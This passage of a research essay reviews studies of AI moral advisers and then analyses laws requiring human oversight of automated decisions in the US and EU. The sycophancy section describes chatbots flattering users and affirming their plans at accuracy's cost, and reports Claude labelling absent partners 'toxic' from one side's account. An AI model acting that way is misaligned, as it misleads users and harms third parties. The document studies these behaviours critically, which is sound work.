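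This works well for the cup. The user has one principle and lacks a fact, and once the software supplies the fact, the answer follows almost as it does in a routine decision. The daughter already has most of the facts. She wants her father to be safe and she wants to respect his wishes, so the adviser would need to know how much each matters to her, and she probably doesn't know herself.

Giubilini and Savulescu partly allow for this. Their adviser could ask a user what she thinks is right in different situations, work out her rules from the answers, and rank several options by how well each fits. So it could use all three forms of advice. It could also store a principle and apply it to later choices, which suits someone who always wants a vegetarian restaurant. But facing a hard case is one way people find out what they value, so what the daughter said about independence after her father's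 first fall may be a poor guide to what she believes after his second.

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, compare this proposal with a Socratic alternative by Lara and Deckers (2020), in which the machine prompts the user to think more carefully. Erler and Müller also distinguish technology that improves a person's abilities from a tool that does the task for her, as a calculator does multiplication. A verdict is like the calculator's answer, but a good question might make the daughter better at her next decision. That would ease the worry about moral deskilling, provided that people tolerate being questioned when they have asked for an answer.

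Erler and Müller warn that the company selling an adviser could program it to nudge users towards the company's own interests or those of its business partners. For example, if a chatbot's owner had a deal with a chain of care homes, the chatbot might often bring up the risk of falls when users ask whether a parent should move into care. They suggest certifying advisers, as is done for some human advisers, and designing them to justify every recommendation in detail. A justification gives users something to check, but it may also make the advice more persuasive whether or not it is sound.

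Other critics object that moral values change with experience, culture and relationships, so a machine should help people reflect, not act as an arbiter. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) summarise this view in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* and add a reason for caution about users. They asked 758 people to imagine seeking an LLM's advice on dilemmas relevant to young adults. People who thought the LLM more likeable or more intelligent also tended to think it more moral, although likeability is not evidence that a chatbot's advice is right. The survey shows only a correlation between these impressions, and no participant received advice.

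An adviser might also be useful before anyone asks a moral question. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a proposed adviser whose roles include identifying dilemmas. If the daughter had asked only what care homes cost, a chatbot could have pointed out that she hadn't mentioned what her father wants.

### As useful as the newspaper's ethicist

People who read an LLM's moral advice generally think well of it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same letters, given one of his replies as an example of style. The newspaper published all 20 after GPT-4's release, so its training data was unlikely to include his answers.

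The 187 participants in the pilot study were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. They didn't know who had written the advice. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Others saw both answers and chose the one they found more useful, which was GPT-4's 57% of the time.

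That preference came mainly from the public, who chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. Experts chose it 55.5% of the time and students 51.3%, and neither figure differed reliably from an even split. The pilot included so few experts that it could have missed a real preference in either direction. It also dates from autumn 2023, so it tested a much weaker model than people use now.

In the main study, 642 people imagined being the reader with the problem. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would prefer a human expert to an AI such as ChatGPT. Of a second group, who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's answer. Of a third group, who read them without labels, 46.3% did.

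Removing the labels changed the result by about seven points, so some people judged the advice less favorably because a machine had written it. The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because the question also changed. The first group chose between two kinds of adviser, and the second chose between two pieces of writing. Someone could find GPT-4's letter more useful and still prefer to talk to a person about her father.

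These participants were also judging advice on other people's problems. Their ratings can't show whether the advice would have changed what the letter writers did, or whether any change would have been for the better.

### Advice that moves moral answers

Several experiments have measured whether people change their moral answers after hearing from a machine. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone else in the room had. The researchers, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Before answering 12 of these, participants heard answers that contradicted what most people think is right.

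One group of participants heard answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard answers from what they believed was an AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A third group heard the same voice add a sentence or two of moral philosophy, and a control group answered alone. The AI answers without reasons had the least influence. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

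Each group had only about 40 people, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The measure of conformity is also puzzling. Venerina and colleagues scored how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, and treated a small distance as conformity. But the predicted answers came from the control group, and the actors and the AI were supposed to contradict those answers. On a literal reading, people with a small distance had resisted the pressure.

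Another of their results doesn't depend on that score. Participants answered both aloud and on a private form. The two answers differed in 56% of cases among those who heard the actors, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people gave in to the actors only in public, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds. It is also possible that nobody felt a need to pretend in front of a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?"

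The daughter's situation is closer to the private form. If a chatbot persuades her, she has nobody to impress, so she probably believes what she accepts, at least for the moment. By contrast, if her brother and two aunts insist that she take her father in, she may agree aloud without changing her mind.

People seem fairly easy to sway in either direction. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem. In one, pulling a switch kills one person and saves five. In the other, saving the five requires pushing the person off a footbridge. After answering, each participant watched a video of ChatGPT arguing against their answer, read the argument aloud, and answered again.

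About 32% reversed their judgement on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. People over 65 reversed more often than students did, though for complete reversals this difference could be due to chance. People who had found the question difficult were more likely to change their answer. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of an LLM made a significant difference.

The machine had an argument for each side, so these reversals are not evidence of which answer was right. A daughter who leaned towards the care home might hear a good case for keeping her father at home, and an equally good case for the care home if she leaned the other way. The experiment also had no group that heard the arguments from a person, and none that answered twice without hearing any arguments. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and some may have thought that the experimenter, who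 had just reminded them of their first answer, expected a different one.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advisers that people already knew. For three months, 62 American military cadets on a strategy course worked with an assistant that was either a humanoid robot or a person. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with about 4 million.

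The assistant first advised the 62 cadets in writing to keep total deaths as low as possible, and 30 changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their original answer. The first advice may have made one consideration more prominent without changing how much the cadets cared about it. The study had no group that received no advice, so it is hard to say how many would have changed their answer anyway.

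Longer conversations may have more lasting effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall result. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The participants always made the final judgement themselves.

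Causing harm would bring about the best result in only half of the dilemmas. Comparing a person's answers to the two halves gives separate scores for reluctance to cause harm and attention to results. Each version of the LLM raised the score that matched its principles. Assuming the scores followed a bell curve, the average person who had talked to the rule-based version was more reluctant to cause harm right after the conversations than about 82% of those who had talked to the other version. Two weeks later, the figure was about 70%.

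Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalized the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions about particular cases. New dilemmas in the last round would have been a stricter test.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about 11 proposed policies that had not come up in the chatbot conversations, including compulsory vaccination, limits on gun ownership and the death penalty. The chatbot that argued from rules made people more reluctant to cause harm, and this reluctance was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The chatbot that argued from results had no such indirect effect. The researchers had expected this, because two people who both care about results can still disagree about what a policy will do.

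These participants ended up closer to the machine's principles even though they made the final decision themselves. So a chatbot needs to do more than avoid telling the daughter what to do. If it always discusses her father in terms of duties and promises, or always in terms of risks and benefits, it may also influence how she thinks about her brother's divorce.

### Donations that stayed the same

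All these experiments measured what people said, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what they did with money. Its 572 participants included people who entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

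| | LLM adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Advisers who named an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount they named | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |

People rated the LLM as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly among the three groups. The amount people had planned to give before the chat strongly predicted how much they gave after it.

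The result doesn't rule out a small effect. Those who talked to the LLM gave £4.60 less on average than those with no adviser. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. If LLM advice lowered donations by a few pounds, the effect would matter a great deal across millions of users.

People in the other experiments may have changed their stated judgements, such as whether it is wrong to pull the switch, because they lost nothing by doing so. Someone who raises her donation from £25 to £40 is £15 poorer if she wins. Most people have also had years to form habits about giving money away, but hardly any time to form views about trolley problems. This fits what Tamura and colleagues found, which is that people were more easily swayed when they found the question hard.

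But a simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5 mostly went along with what participants already wanted, whereas the machines in the other experiments argued for a fixed position or against the participant's own. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions.

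Advice that pushes people towards a particular choice can change what they do. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues in which people behaved more dishonestly after receiving advice that encouraged dishonesty, whether it came from a person or an AI. To test whether advice affects judgement and conduct differently, researchers could tell an LLM to argue for larger donations, then ask people how much someone ought to give and record how much they give themselves. If only the first figure rose, the advice would have changed people's judgement but not their conduct.

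The 20 identical answers also matter for the tests of models' moral reasoning described earlier, because a model's answer to a researcher may be quite different from its advice to someone who has hinted at what she wants to hear. For example, a daughter who writes "I just can't cope any more" may get different advice about her father than if she had written "I'd never forgive myself".

### Handing over the judgement

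Experiments can't show how often people leave moral judgements to a chatbot in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

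The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, this potential arises when the user hands moral questions over to the AI, because its values could then replace hers. They rated this on four levels.

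| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | She sometimes asks for its opinion on values but keeps her own authority |
| Moderate | She regularly uses it to judge right and wrong, for example by asking if she is a good person |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it, for example by saying she trusts only its ethical guidance |

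The daughter's single question would probably count as mild. Severe cases were rare, making up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, but at those rates 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include at least 10,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind, including distorted beliefs and actions, appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

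In the moderate and severe cases about values, users most often wanted a judgement of somebody else's character. They asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude replied with labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told them to leave. Users rarely objected. They had given Claude only their own side of these quarrels. If the daughter complains that her brother never helps, a chatbot might call him selfish without having been told that he has been paying their father's heating bills.

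Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user recognised that she had adopted a value judgement that wasn't hers. They could detect this only if she mentioned it in the same conversation, so finding no cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. They did find people who regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Some said of the message, "it wasn't me".

The four levels can miss dependence, and they can also count reliance that may be harmless. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so someone who asks one moral question every night for a year would never look dependent. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deference isn't a problem in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors. A user who asks Claude for a judgement and agrees with it on reflection has not been harmed.

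Users seem to like these exchanges. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

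### Telling people what they want to hear

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. If people give higher ratings to answers that side with them, the chatbot learns to side with users. Sharma and colleagues tested a rating model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it still sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher.

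A fair test of whether chatbots flatter users compares them with people, since friends flatter too. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison in a 2026 paper in *Science*, whose title states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". Maier and colleagues point out that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, a forum where people like to argue, which weakens the comparison because almost anyone would seem agreeable beside them.

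The donation experiment avoided this by giving the LLM and the human advisers similar instructions and the same task. The LLM still affirmed people's plans almost twice as often. Outright challenges were rare from both the LLM (0%) and the humans (3%). But people were deciding how much to give to charity, and nobody had wronged anyone, so approving of a £20 donation is fairly harmless. Approval is riskier in a quarrel, where it could encourage someone who plans to stop speaking to her brother to go ahead and lose the relationship.

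People in the same experiment noticed the LLM's flattery, describing its advice as more in line with their first opinion and more reassuring about it. But the more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, and this held equally for human advisers and the LLM. A daughter wary of manipulation may therefore be suspicious of a chatbot that tells her to wait and talk to her father again, but not of one that flatters her by saying she has already done more than enough.

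Sycophancy also weakens the case for an adviser that works from the user's own principles. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted software that would hold people to their standards when fear or tiredness interfered, but a sycophantic model adapts to the user's fear and tiredness as well as to their principles.

### Whether to move a parent into care

Anthropic has a constitution for its models, OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec, and training now often includes examples generated from such documents. For moral advice, a document like this has to specify when the model should give a view, when it should help the user think, and what it should do after the user has decided.

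The scale used by Sharma and colleagues gives its best rating to a model that offers several perspectives and doesn't impose a judgement. They hold that each person must discover her values for herself. Drawing on their work with cadets, Tossell and colleagues similarly recommend that an adviser present competing values together, so that the person sees the trade-off at once and isn't swayed first one way and then the other.

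Applied to the father, this would suit the main question but not everything the daughter might bring up in the same conversation.

| What she raises | A suitable reply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He left the gas on last night and doesn't remember it | A clear view that someone should check on him today | The danger is immediate and hardly anyone would disagree |
| Whether to move him into care | The main considerations, and the facts still missing | His safety, his wishes and her own life conflict |
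| She has nearly decided but feels sick about it | Questions about what is troubling her | She may have a reason she hasn't yet put into words |
| Whether she is a bad daughter | Sympathy, and an honest account of what she has and hasn't tried | Automatic reassurance would be worth little to her |
| She has chosen a home and wants help telling him | Help with what she wants to say | She asked for help with the conversation, not for a new debate |

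On the main question, a chatbot would probably help most by asking whether her father can still make his own decisions. If he can, whether he moves is up to him, and she has to decide what to offer him and how hard to press. It could then ask whether anyone has looked into why he falls, and whether he has ever seen a care home he could bear. Perhaps he would accept a month's trial after his next hospital appointment.

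She might then ask what the chatbot thinks. Refusing to answer would be a little evasive, since its choice of questions already reflects some view of what matters. It could say that it leans towards more help at home for now, because he has been so clear about his wishes, but that a third fall would change the balance. She could then disagree with a stated reason, which is easier than noticing a slant in its questions. But the conformity experiment suggests that reasons also make a machine's view influential. The chatbot could reduce this effect by asking for her view first, as an office might do with its caseworkers.

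A rule that protects only the user's values doesn't protect the father, who isn't in the conversation. Suppose the daughter says she wants to sell his house before he changes his will. A chatbot that helped her clarify her own values and act on them would be helping her against him. Sharma and colleagues left users with malicious aims out of their analysis, reasoning that a model shouldn't empower them. Most selfishness is milder than malice, and tired people are often unsure how much of it is in their motives. In this case, the chatbot should say plainly that the house is no reason to move him.

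Once she has decided, respecting her choice means helping her carry it out without writing every word for her. The people who regretted their messages had sent something that didn't sound like them. The chatbot could ask what she most wants her father to understand and build the letter around her answer.

A thumbs-up that evening would show that the daughter liked the reply. To find out whether the advice was good, a developer could ask consenting users the same question three months later. By then, the daughter would have visited the home or driven out to the house a dozen times, and would know whether she still thinks the decision was hers.

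## Laws that require a human decision maker

Legislatures in the United States and Europe have passed laws meant to keep people in charge of decisions that machines help make. These laws differ in what they require the person to do, and therefore in what happens if she does nothing.

| A person must | Example | When she acts | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Arizona's HB 2175, on health insurance | Before the insurer denies care | The insurer may not deny it |
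| Corroborate the machine's output | California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | Before the employer relies mainly on the output | The employer may not use the output |
| Be able to intervene | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | While the system is in use | The output can take effect |
| Review on request | Colorado's SB 26-189, on jobs, loans, housing and other services | After a decision has gone against someone | The decision stands |

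### A doctor for every denial

Since July 2026, Arizona health plans have needed a medical director's judgement before they can refuse to pay for care because it is medically unnecessary. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, the director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Software may still gather the records, apply the plan's rules and recommend a decision.

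The rule requires a human decision maker only for denials, so it guards against wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. Finnish Customs similarly lets software grant some requests for review but not refuse them. This makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it, but it also makes refusing more expensive. If a medical director costs $200 an hour and needs 15 minutes for a file, each denial costs the plan $50, which is more than it would save by refusing a $40 blood test.

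The word "individually" matters because, in Knight's account, reviewers at large plans often study the hardest cases, glance at the rest and approve the whole batch, and the system then records a name and a time. CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, produced Knight's article, so the article's description of the industry needs independent confirmation.

Independent judgement is harder to enforce than individual review. A director with a target like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth could open every file, agree with the software every time and call each decision her own. To prove otherwise, a regulator would need evidence of how she worked, such as how long each file was open and whether she ever looked at the nurse's notes.

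### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

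The act doesn't define "primarily", and Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) predicts that early enforcement and litigation will centre on the word. A manager might, for example, dismiss a delivery driver after a low score from the software and two customer complaints. A court could ask whether the score counted for more than the complaints, but the manager may not know. It could ask whether he would have dismissed a driver with the same complaints and a good score, which the company's records might show. Or it could ask whether the score drew his attention to the driver, in which case any dismissal prompted by a score might count as based primarily on the software.

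Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees, because the employer holds the records. But here the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and doesn't mention dismissal. The wording looks like a leftover from earlier versions of the bill, which also covered deactivation, a platform's removal of a gig worker (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). Crowell & Moring read the clause as covering dismissals, but an employer's lawyer might argue that it doesn't.

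The act also allows weak corroboration. The human may use personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses, or just the data that produced the output. A reviewer who confirms that the software added up its figures correctly could claim to have corroborated the result. Robodebt's bills would have passed the same kind of check. The act doesn't require the reviewer to have any training, to spend any particular time or to hear from the employee.

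Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The final act instead gives employees a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. National Law Review (2026) notes that employees may still try to sue under another California law, which lets them enforce the labour code on behalf of themselves and others. It also reports that Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025.

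The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper two-hour review costs the employer $120, and the penalty is the only risk, skipping the review saves money on average when the chance of having to pay is below 24%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would make skipping reviews much riskier for an employer that did so hundreds of times.

### A second look in Colorado

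Colorado allows a company to let software decide alone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software materially influences decisions in areas such as education, employment, housing, loans or insurance. The company must tell people beforehand that it uses the software. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a chance for "meaningful human review".

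The act defines this kind of review. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence available
- have training for the task
- not default to the machine's output
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

These requirements match three of the four conditions for advice: knowing the reasons, getting other information and being able to change the result. They don't cover the fourth, being able to disagree without a penalty. The state's draft rules of August 2026 addressed it by protecting reviewers from retaliation and from steering by senior managers (Duane Morris, 2026). The draft also required a different person from the original decision maker to do the review where feasible, barred reviewers from using automated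 decision tools in the review, and gave them 45 days to finish. The state has since revised the rules.

A company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only to people who ask for it. For example, if a retailer rejected 4,000 job applicants and each review took half an hour, reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If only 5% of the applicants asked, the reviews would take 100 hours, and the retailer would have a much weaker argument that offering them was commercially unreasonable.

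Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors that determine whether a review is reasonable include the potential harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified reviewers are available. A company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence. The rules become final 20 days after publication, but a federal court order restricts enforcement of the act while a lawsuit continues.

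Under the act, whether a debtor can ask for a human review appears to depend on who the creditor is. The adopted rules cover debt collection, so someone who owed money to a private lender could ask for a review if software had turned down her request for lower repayments. If she owed the money to a county benefits office, she apparently could not. The act lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but the Colorado Department of Law believes it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The department encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services.

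The act also exempts tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review, even though a summary that leaves out the mother's phone call could change the decision.

Businesses and consumer advocates have argued most about when software "materially influences" a decision. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the October draft of the rules presumed it did if the decision maker saw a score or recommendation and the decision matched it. In one of the draft's examples, the presumption applies to a promotion even if the manager also interviews every candidate and reads their files. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption.

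As with credit scores, a match between the scores and the promotions doesn't alone prove that the scores influenced the managers. A company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that managers who never see the scores promote almost the same people.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes a similar dispute about the review itself. Witnesses and commenters asked whether a review is meaningful because it is independent and thorough or because the reviewer changes the outcome. Counting changes would be a poor test on its own. If the software is right 98% of the time, an excellent reviewer will confirm nearly everything, and a company could raise its count by reversing decisions at random. But a reviewer who has confirmed 5,000 decisions in a row should have to show that she would notice a bad one.

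### Being able to step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, dismissal, lending and public benefits. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

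These duties have not yet taken effect. In a change that came into force in July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that Article 14 requires something quite different from Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case. Many people read Article 22's ban on "solely" automated decisions as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux classify the oversight that Article 14 requires as human on the loop, where the process runs unless a person intervenes, and that person must be prepared and able to do so effectively.

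A company could therefore satisfy one test and fail the other. An official who approves 500 refusals with one click is in the loop, because no refusal takes effect without her click, but she is in no position to catch a mistake. A supervisor who reliably stops bad decisions and leaves the rest alone serves the purpose of Article 14, but the decisions she leaves alone may still be solely automated under Article 22.

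The timing of oversight also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish oversight that can stop a decision before it takes effect, that checks past decisions to improve later ones, and that sets limits in advance. An employer could have a supervisor review every dismissal before it takes effect, audit dismissals at the end of each month, or block the software from recommending the dismissal of anyone on sick leave. The monthly audit might help later employees, but it doesn't help one whom the software has already wrongly selected.

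Baum and Laux add that two people in the same position may think differently. One radiologist forms her own view of an X-ray and then compares it with the software's, while another sees the image largely through the software's highlights. The law might treat their signatures alike, but only the first radiologist gives the patient an independent check. Similarly, a manager who has looked at productivity scores every morning for a year may find it hard to think about his staff without the scores.

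### The use of force

Terms like "human in the loop" have an especially long history in debates about autonomous weapons, where a wrong decision can kill people. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

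The word "appropriate" allows very different arrangements. A ship's defences may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, so an officer exercises her judgement earlier, when she decides where and when to switch the system on. In Baum and Laux's terms, she sets limits in advance. This works well on the open sea but less well in a town, where a family may walk into the area an hour after she has made her decision.

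Governments have discussed international rules at the United Nations for years. Under a 2023 mandate, a group of government experts was to formulate elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. States disagree even about what kind of human control the rules should require.

### One dismissal under three sets of rules

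Suppose that in January 2028 a warehouse uses software to rank the people who pack its parcels. One packer works eight-hour shifts, but for six weeks she has spent two hours of each shift training new staff. In the other six hours she packs 100 items an hour, the same rate as her colleagues. The software divides her 600 items by eight hours and gives her a score of 75. The target is 90, so it recommends dismissal. Her manager has ten minutes to review the recommendation. He opens the log, confirms the 600 items and the eight hours, and signs the dismissal.

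In California, the employer has probably relied primarily on the software. It might argue that the act's exemption for calculators applies because the software only divides one number by another, but the software also recommends dismissals, which a calculator doesn't do. The manager then has to corroborate the decision, and he can argue that he did, because the log matches the score. The score is misleading, but under the act that matters only if he concludes so himself. The packer receives a notice that a human corroborated the output, along with a contact and the right to a description of her data, but the act gives her no right to a second review.

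In Colorado, the employer didn't need the manager to spend those ten minutes. If the state can enforce the act by then, the packer can ask for a review, and the reviewer has to consider the primary evidence available, such as the training rota. She could also ask the employer to correct the record to show that she packed for six hours, although the act doesn't require it to correct the score itself. With six hours in the calculation, her rate is 100 and there is no longer a case for dismissing her. But she has to know what to ask for, and she may have no wages while she waits.

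In the EU, a court applying the current Article 22 would ask whether the manager really took part in the decision. He had the authority to refuse, but he lacked the information that mattered and didn't hear from the packer. Uber lost a case about three of its drivers on similar grounds. If the court found that the dismissal was in effect based on the score alone, the employer would need an exception to the ban, and if it relied on a contract or consent, it would have to let her contest the decision. Article 14 would by then require the software to have tools for human oversight, and the employer would need to assign trained people to use them. Those duties concern how the employer runs the whole system, so breaching them would not automatically undo her dismissal.

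| | Human check before dismissal | Is the manager's check enough? | What the packer can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Required if the employer relied primarily on the score | Arguably | Get a description of her data and complain to the Labor Commissioner |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Not required | Not as a meaningful human review | Ask for a review, if one is commercially reasonable |
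| GDPR, Article 22 | Required, unless an exception applies | Probably not | Challenge the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system must make oversight possible | Doubtful, without training and information | Complain to a regulator |

In California, if the manager had spent two more minutes calling the shift supervisor and had heard about the training, he would have had to conclude that the score was incomplete, and the employer could not have used it. The packer would have been better off under a law that combined Colorado's definition of review with California's timing, because a trained person would have had to look at the evidence before she lost her job. If the warehouse dismisses 300 people a year and each review takes an hour, the reviews would take 300 hours a year.

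### Can people do what these laws assume?

Ben Green, who ran the simulated bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks that most such laws rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued, in outline:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm and correct its mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
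3. So the oversight gives little protection against a flawed algorithm.
4. It makes the algorithm look safe all the same, so agencies adopt tools that they should have rejected and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

Research on bail gives considerable support to the second premise. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but about a tenth did better. People can sometimes improve on an algorithm's decisions, so a law based on the assumption that they always can, or that they never can, is wrong.

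The last step is a claim about how agencies behave, and it needs separate evidence. Australia's government launched Robodebt without meaningful human intervention, so it evidently didn't need the reassurance of a human reviewer. Other agencies may be more cautious. A researcher could test this by comparing how many risky systems agencies bought before and after a rule on human oversight, and how often they cited a human reviewer in their business cases as a reason to go ahead.

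Wilson and colleagues similarly criticize loose use of the phrase "human in the loop". They call it humanwashing, after greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. In early work on remotely controlled machines, the loop was real. A robot's sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the motors, and a person could be part of that circuit. When the packer is dismissed, no information about it goes back to the software, so calling her manager part of a loop suggests a correction that never happens.

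They also point out that the law can give companies a reason to add a token human. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, and some GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions. A company could escape such rules by adding someone to click a button. This is a strong objection to rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions, although the SCHUFA judgment narrowed the loophole. It is weaker against the newer American acts, because adding a person who does nothing doesn't remove the duties they impose. Colorado's duties depend on how much the software influences the decision, and California's strictest ones on whether the employer relied primarily on it.

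*Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper. Wilson and colleagues plan to survey and observe the people whom organisations describe as in the loop, and to measure how often they override the machine. Those observations would show how common humanwashing is.

### Making the oversight real

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this criticism. They agree that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they see this as a reason to design it properly. In their view, an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately by choosing particular people, training them, giving them time and tools, and making clear who is responsible for what. It should then judge the result by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Baum and Laux are among their co-authors, so the two papers aren't independent support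 for each other.

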